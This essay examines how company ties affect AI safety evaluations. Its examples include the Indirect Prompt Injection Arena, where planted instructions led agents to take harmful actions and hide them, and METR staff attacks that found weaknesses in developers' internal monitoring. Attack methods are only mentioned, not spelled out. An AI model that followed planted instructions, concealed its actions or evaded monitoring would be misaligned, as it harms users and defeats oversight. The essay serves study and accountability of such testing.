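The Arena's results became outdated just as quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the competition, but by the time the preprint came out in March 2026, Google already had a newer and much more resistant model. Further delay would have made the ranking less useful to businesses choosing an agent.

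Attack methods change as well. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences whose inventors had reported an attack success rate of zero. A published defence can give customers false confidence until somebody publishes an attack that defeats it.

Authors probably choose preprints for reasons besides speed. They can release a preprint on a date that suits all the partners, cite it in a product announcement and still submit it to a conference later. Company researchers may also have less need for reviewed papers than academics, whose appointments and grants often depend on them.

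Reviewers can still improve a study considerably when they see only the text. In seven of the Arena's 41 scenarios, a program checked the agent's action and no judge scored its reply, so a success didn't require a finding that the agent had hidden anything, although concealment is the preprint's main subject. Two other scenarios relied only on the judge of the reply. A careful reviewer would probably ask for separate success rates for these nine scenarios.

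The same reviewer might ask why the abstract gives 272,000 attempts while the introduction gives "240K+". To pass, an agent's reply had to score above 7 out of 10 on each criterion. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Reviewers could also ask how much the ranking changes with a threshold of 6 or 8.

A reviewer with only the material Gray Swan has made public could find an error in the Arena's scoring rules but couldn't tell whether the judge applied them correctly to the roughly 60 successes against Claude Opus 4.5. Confidential access for reviewers would help, if the partners agreed to it. CAISI and UK AISI could recount the successes, but both have employees among the authors, so readers would still lack an independent check.

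Peer review is therefore most useful for the parts of a joint study that the partners have published in full. If they withhold data, review may still improve the paper's definitions and statistics, but readers have to trust the partners for the main counts, as they did with the preprint.

### What a company's name on a paper means

The Arena preprint has 31 authors. Eleven are listed under Meta, nine under Gray Swan, three each under OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI, and two under UK AISI. Employees of the three model developers, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, make up more than half of the authors, although Gray Swan ran the study and wrote it up.

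A company's name on a joint preprint can mean that it paid for the study, gave access to a model, designed scenarios, analysed results or approved the text. These roles involve very different amounts of control. A company that only supplied access may have had no influence on the findings, while one that approved the text could have had a veto without doing any of the research. The number of company authors is a poor guide to how much control the company had, since it might list everyone who attended the meetings.

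A contribution statement partly clarifies what each organization did. The one by Dziemian and colleagues shows that Meta helped build the test and that OpenAI only commented on the paper.

But elsewhere in the preprint they write that they designed the scenarios with UK AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Amazon has no listed author and no entry in the contribution statement. OpenAI's part also appears larger here than in that statement. Its staff may have made a few scenario suggestions that nobody thought worth recording, or the statement may be incomplete.

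The funding is also hard to trace. The preprint lists UK AISI and "frontier labs" as sponsors, but the contribution statement doesn't identify the labs or give amounts. The statement also leaves unclear whether OpenAI's feedback was optional advice or a review that Gray Swan had to complete before release. A sentence such as "OpenAI commented on a draft, and Gray Swan decided what to change" could have clarified this.

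A preprint's listed affiliations can leave out relevant roles. A footnote links Andy Zou to Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, but his co-founders, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, appear only under Gray Swan. The listing omits their professorships and Kolter's appointment to OpenAI's board.

Many journals use CRediT, a standard list of fourteen contributor roles that includes funding, analysis and writing the first draft. Using it would make joint papers on agents easier to interpret, particularly if the partners assigned roles to individuals as well as companies. CRediT has no role for someone with the power to block publication, so partners would need to add one.

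### What the law and the White House accord encourage

European law gives developers a reason to seek outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcement a year later, using measures such as requesting access to models or recalling them. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, or by other appropriate means. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

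The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it take on specific duties. The main one is to ensure that qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This isn't required if a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators' expertise may be academic or professional, so a university group can qualify. Evaluators must follow security and confidentiality rules, and the developer must give them adequate access, which can include internal activations, chains of thought and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

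A co-authored study would not satisfy this duty just by having outside authors. The Arena, for instance, tested only prompt injection, so it did not assess some of the systemic risks that the Code specifies, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Its participants also had no access to model internals. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design, so the company would struggle to present it as an independent evaluation of Claude.

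The same study might be more useful as evidence to a developer that did not help write it. Google had a model in the Arena but no employees among the authors, so it could argue more convincingly that the result was independent. It would still need other evaluators for the risks that the Arena did not cover. A university could do such an evaluation and publish it with the developer's staff as co-authors, but it would be safer to limit the company's role to providing access and correcting factual errors, and to state this in the paper.

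The American incentive is weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside assessor and an independent committee of the board. Under the third commitment, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

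Most joint studies would not meet that commitment either, because they test how a model behaves, not whether the company's controls work. The Arena's organisers asked companies to switch off the filters around their models, which are among the controls an auditor would want to examine. The METR staff member's attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring come much closer to meeting the commitment. An academic group could do similar testing if a company gave it similar access, and the two could then report the assessment in a joint paper.

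The signatories have wide discretion over what counts as compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord is not a law, appoints no common auditor and doesn't specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They also wrote that it may make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations as the technology develops. A developer that expects this has a further reason to work with outside testers now, while it can still influence the methods. None of the six companies has given that as its motive.

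## How company ties may affect findings, and what guards against it

A tester who depends on a developer for money, access or a future job can publish a misleading result without falsifying any data. Testing an agent involves dozens of judgement calls, such as which models to include and what to count as harm, and most have several defensible answers. If the tester keeps choosing the answer that suits the developer, perhaps without noticing, the choices together skew the result.

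### Where a tie can act

Suppose the email assistant's developer pays a university group to test it. The money could influence which questions the group studies. The group might study planted instructions, which the developer already wants to fix, and never ask whether the assistant steers users towards paid services. The paper could be correct in every detail, so nobody would find the bias by reading it. Someone who compared a few hundred funded and unfunded papers might notice which subjects the funded researchers avoid.

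The choice of models and settings can also bias a result. The group might compare the developer's newest model with a rival's model from the year before, or let only one of them reason before acting. Readers can spot these choices because papers normally list model versions and settings, and another group can repeat the test on equal terms.

A developer can influence a finding by limiting evaluators' access to a model or their time to test it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or the evaluators may have run out of time. Readers can't tell which without a record of what the evaluators asked for and what the company refused, and evaluators can publish that record only if their contract allows it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, lets Apollo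 list the questions it couldn't assess.

Wording is easier to check. If the assistant hid a wrong payment in 12 of 100 runs, the group could accurately write that it "usually disclosed its mistakes" or that it "hid about one mistake in eight". Readers can compare the abstract with the results to see whether the summary is too favorable, but they would need the earlier drafts to find out who asked for the more favorable wording.

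Unpublished results leave the least evidence, since there is no paper to examine. If the partners announced the study when it began, readers can at least notice that its results never appeared. Otherwise the only clue is a pattern across many studies. Small studies vary a lot by chance, so some should come out badly for the company. If none do, somebody has probably withheld the unfavorable results.

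### What research on sponsorship has found

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Studies paid for by the manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). So if 40 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 51 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often, which suggests that wording is one of the ways sponsorship affects findings.

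The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual measures of quality and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. A reviewer who checked only these measures would have missed the difference in results. Part of that difference may be innocent, because a company may pay for trials mainly when it already expects a drug to work.

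Unlike a drug company, which hopes its trial will succeed, researchers who attack an agent often hope the agent will fail, because successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones. Independent papers on agents may therefore exaggerate the danger, and a gap between sponsored and independent results wouldn't show which were wrong.

Studies of AI research have measured industry's presence more than its effect on findings. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These figures are old, but they show that academics depended on companies for large models before today's agents existed.

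In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety and reliability research from five leading AI companies with that from six American universities. They selected 1,178 papers on these topics from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems in use, such as biased answers, declined. They also found large gaps in research on areas including health care, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

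Companies avoiding questions about products already on sale would produce this pattern. But a company also has good reason to test before release, while it can still change the model. Universities can't easily fill the gap because they lack data on how people use the products. The study counted topics, so it doesn't show whether company papers reached more favorable conclusions.

None of these three studies compares sponsored tests of agents with independent ones. To do that, researchers would need pairs of tests on the same model version, with similar attacks and scoring but different funding. They would first have to find out who paid for each test, which can be hard. Even the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's preprint lists its sponsors only as UK AISI and "frontier labs".

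### The best and worst models in the Arena

At first sight, the Arena's results look suspiciously favorable to Anthropic, which proposed the competition and had employees among the authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%. Google, which had no employees among the authors, developed the model with the highest rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

Chance alone would produce this pattern fairly often. Six of the 13 models came from companies with authors on the preprint (three from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Meta), and seven came from companies without. If the ranking had nothing to do with authorship, the probability of a "connected" model at one end and an "unconnected" one at the other would be:

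6/13 × 7/12 ≈ 27%

The rest of the ranking doesn't follow authorship closely either. Meta had eleven authors, more than any other organisation, but its SecAlign 70B was one of the open-weight models, which Dziemian and colleagues describe as generally more vulnerable when they reran the successful attacks. Amazon helped design the scenarios, and 51% of the rerun attacks worked on its Nova 1 Premier. xAI had no authors, but its Grok 4 came just behind the Claude models, alongside OpenAI's. A Google model came first in Gray Swan's later tracker.

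The gap between Claude and Gemini also has possible explanations unrelated to company ties. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro resisted far more of the attacks in the rerun. That result may overstate its resistance, though, because nobody had developed attacks against Gemini 3 Pro during the competition.

Several features of the design guard against favouritism. Each participant saw different false names for the models, and these names set the order of the list, so the default model was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. In all but two scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action, and it would favour a partner's model only if someone wrote it to do so.

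These safeguards are incomplete. The models' names were hidden from attackers but not from the organisers, and an experienced attacker may recognise a model by its style. The settings also differed, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with written reasoning and the other models ran without it. In the one direct comparison, reasoning made Kimi somewhat harder to attack, so the difference may have helped Gemini and put Opus at a disadvantage. But the attackers' most successful tactic imitated an agent's reasoning, and the organisers don't know how well it works on models that reason first.

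The choice of measure had a larger effect. On the published measure, which generally required the agent to hide what it had done, attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Opus. Counting every harmful action, hidden or not, would lower the ratio to about eight (16% against 2%). Opus might not be the most robust model on that measure, since Dziemian and colleagues give a range of 1% to 3% for the more robust models, including GPT-5. It is unclear from the contribution statement which partner suggested the concealment rule. There is a good scientific case for the rule, because a hidden attack is harder for the user to correct, but it happens to suit the company that proposed the competition.

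A rerun by people with no ties to any developer would help settle the matter. They would write new scenarios, so that no company had helped design the tasks, and run every attack several times on every model, with reasoning both on and off. They would report harmful actions and hidden harmful actions separately. People who didn't know which model they were reading would check a sample of the language model judge's verdicts.

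If Opus kept its lead, the company's involvement in the study would be unlikely to explain it. If the lead shrank only on the new scenarios, the likely cause would be how the original ones were selected. If it shrank when people did the scoring instead of the judge, the likely cause would be the original scoring. UK AISI and CAISI have the data for much of this work, but they are also co-authors, so a university might be a better choice. The university would have to collect its own attacks while the companies still offered the old models.

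### FrontierMath and late disclosure

Readers at least knew from the start that companies had taken part in the Arena, but they learned only later that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed the funding for the first time in a revised version of its paper.

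OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions, though Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's access.

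When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25% announced in December 2024. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the model, the problem set and the computing power had all changed. But to judge the 25% score, readers needed to know who had paid for the problems, who could see the answers, whether the promise not to train on them was in writing, and who had run the test. Knowing who paid would not have been enough, since a company can fund a benchmark without seeing the questions.

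The same details matter for agents. If a developer sees the planted emails before the test, its assistant may resist those emails but still follow instructions in new ones.

### Paid and unpaid evaluators

Stanford researchers distinguish "second-party" evaluators, who work under contract to the developer, from third-party researchers, who don't. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) urges developers to work with both. Accenture is a second-party evaluator for Anthropic by this definition, although Anthropic describes the work as independent evaluation. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

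Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's success. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. A report that Claude agents hide their mistakes could therefore cost Accenture sales as well as a testing contract. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed this conflict of interest. Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic didn't respond.

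Under Anthropic's own test of independence, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet the requirement not to depend on Anthropic. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so losing Anthropic's fees would barely affect it, though such a loss would matter to a small evaluator. But a firm can have a strong interest in a product without depending on it, and Accenture has a consulting business line built on Claude.

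Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years, but they describe the purpose differently. Anthropic wrote that the money would build capacity "in this area", meaning embedded evaluation. Accenture described both companies' spending more broadly, as investment in AI safety. It is unclear how much of either sum will pay people to examine Claude.

METR, by contrast, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It can afford to refuse because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as it announced in August 2026. Its remaining ties to the companies are harder to give up. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement that companies had given the group non-public access and computing credits. In a more recent report, METR said that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs, and that some people on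 the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

The field is so small that a rule against all personal ties would exclude many of the best testers. According to NPR, METR has a new policy of weighing the skills it needs against potential bias. This seems sensible, but outsiders can judge the policy only if METR discloses whom it kept off a project and why.

Donations also can't replace access to an unreleased model, because only the developer can provide it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

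The table compares the evaluators that Anthropic had named by mid-October 2026. The publication terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Evaluator at Anthropic | Who pays | Other known ties | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | METR, from donations | Non-public access, free use of products, shared workplace, personal relationships | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
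| SecureBio | Not stated | Needs access from the company it tests | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Joint business built on Claude | More limited than METR's |

A company may also want to buy its evaluator. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in favour of its independence, but an evaluator's owners and staff may find it hard to write harshly about a company that could make them rich.

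### Do outside evaluations mainly serve the companies?

Some critics within the AI safety community argue that these arrangements benefit developers more than the public. They say a dangerous result matters only if it stops a release, and the company can usually release the model anyway. They also object that outsiders have to show a model is dangerous, often within two weeks, when the company should have to show it is safe. In their view, evaluators also spend charitable and public money on tests the company would otherwise have to pay for, and the company can cite a respected evaluator when it launches the model.

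Defenders reply that a law requiring outside tests is much easier to pass and enforce if competent testers and proven methods already exist. Some laws on advanced AI are in force or on the way in Europe and in American states such as California and New York, but they fall well short of requiring companies to let outsiders test every model. Defenders also point out that people often move between banks and financial regulators because few others understand the business. They would rather judge an evaluator by its specific decisions than by where its staff used to work.

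The critics have a strong case that developers hold the power, since a developer chooses its evaluator and can choose a different one next year without giving a reason. Their claim that the tests have little value is weaker, because evaluators have done more than praise the companies. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had cut its testing time short, and METR's staff found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

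How evaluators word their conclusions partly determines who bears the burden of proof. If a group tests an assistant for ten days and finds no concealment, it can write that the assistant appears safe, or that ten days were too short to support a claim of safety. The second wording leaves the company still needing to show that the assistant is safe. An evaluator that hopes to be invited to test the next model may be tempted to use the first.

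### Paying through a common fund

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). One proposal is for developers to pay into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the figures they used, that came to $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American listed company pays its financial auditors.

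Critics cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's position is uncomfortably similar, because its evaluation client also pays it for other work. Nothing suggests that Accenture has overlooked anything, and its evaluation work had barely begun when the criticism started.

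A common fund would make it much harder for a developer to reward a friendly tester or drop a critical one. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. But they want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to provide the initial money and bring the founding members together. If the developers could appoint most of the non-profit's board, it would have the same conflict of interest.

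The fund would also need the power to make developers give assessors enough access. A developer that pays its share can still give a chosen assessor only four days with an old version of the model. Koivula and Tlaie state that assessors must have sufficient access, but a voluntary fund has no obvious way to compel developers to provide it. The fund could at least publish the name of any company that refused.

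Anthropic agrees that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources, and intends to try different arrangements until such a system exists. Its promised $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, at least four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie had in mind, although some of it may go to things other than assessments. The money for a pooled fund therefore seems to exist, but there is no agreement to let somebody else spend it.

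Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period, as British listed companies must do with their auditors. That might work badly at first because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A new team would spend its first weeks learning the company's systems. Rotating some of a team's members may be better than replacing the whole organisation.

Their plan also includes a protected channel where assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Employees may need such a channel as much as assessors do. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description.

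### Declared interests and registered plans

Declaring interests is the easiest safeguard. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about conflicts of interest and test conditions. A useful declaration for an agent study would cover direct payment, free computing, shared offices, recent or promised jobs, equity and other business with the developer. It would also name anyone who saw the test tasks in advance.

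Research in medicine shows the limits of disclosure. Lundh and colleagues could compare sponsored studies with others only because researchers could identify the sponsors, yet they still found a difference between the two groups. Readers who know about a tie can treat a result with more caution, but they can't tell how much to correct for it.

Registering a test plan in advance makes later changes to it visible. Before the first run, the partners would deposit a dated document with an outside registry, listing the model versions, settings, number of runs, definition of success and main measure. Medical journals have long required similar registration for clinical trials. If the university group registered "any wrong payment the assistant fails to report" as its main measure, it couldn't quietly switch to a more favorable one after seeing the results.

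Attack competitions are harder to plan because participants invent their methods as they go, but the organisers can still set the scoring rules and the main comparison in advance. The Arena's pass mark of 7 out of 10 came from earlier competitions, which gives some protection against choosing a mark to suit the results. A dated plan would have let readers confirm that the mark was set beforehand, and see whether the organisers had always meant the headline rate to depend on concealment. For an unreleased model, the registry could keep the plan private until launch.

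Registration also helps readers notice missing studies. If a registry lists 20 tests of a company's agents and readers can find only 12 reports, they know to ask about the other eight.

### Replication and the right to publish

Independent replication can catch errors that a declaration or a plan would miss, such as a faulty scoring program. It doesn't have to repeat the whole study. Participants in the Arena submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and a second group could have people score a random sample of 500 to estimate how often the automated judges were wrong. Because only about one submission in eight succeeded, the group would do better to draw extra cases from those the judges had marked as successful. Rerunning the attacks would require the developer to keep the tested version available. Someone would also have to pay for replication, which may only confirm a known result.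 A common fund could set aside part of its budget for this.

A right to publish helps prevent unwelcome results from being withheld, and outside reviewers have begun to get better terms. In mid-October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. METR may also publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Six METR staff members have office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

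Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, with wider publication rights for those it gives more access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, who carry out narrow investigations, need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

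It would make more sense to let groups publish narrow studies without the company's approval too. A group that sees less of the company's confidential material has less to leak, so the company has a weaker reason to control its report. Without this freedom, a university team would need permission to publish an unwelcome result from its first project with a developer, which is likely to be narrow. If Anthropic won't give up approval in the lowest tier, it could publish a dated list of every evaluation it has approved or refused, so that outsiders could at least see when a report had been blocked.
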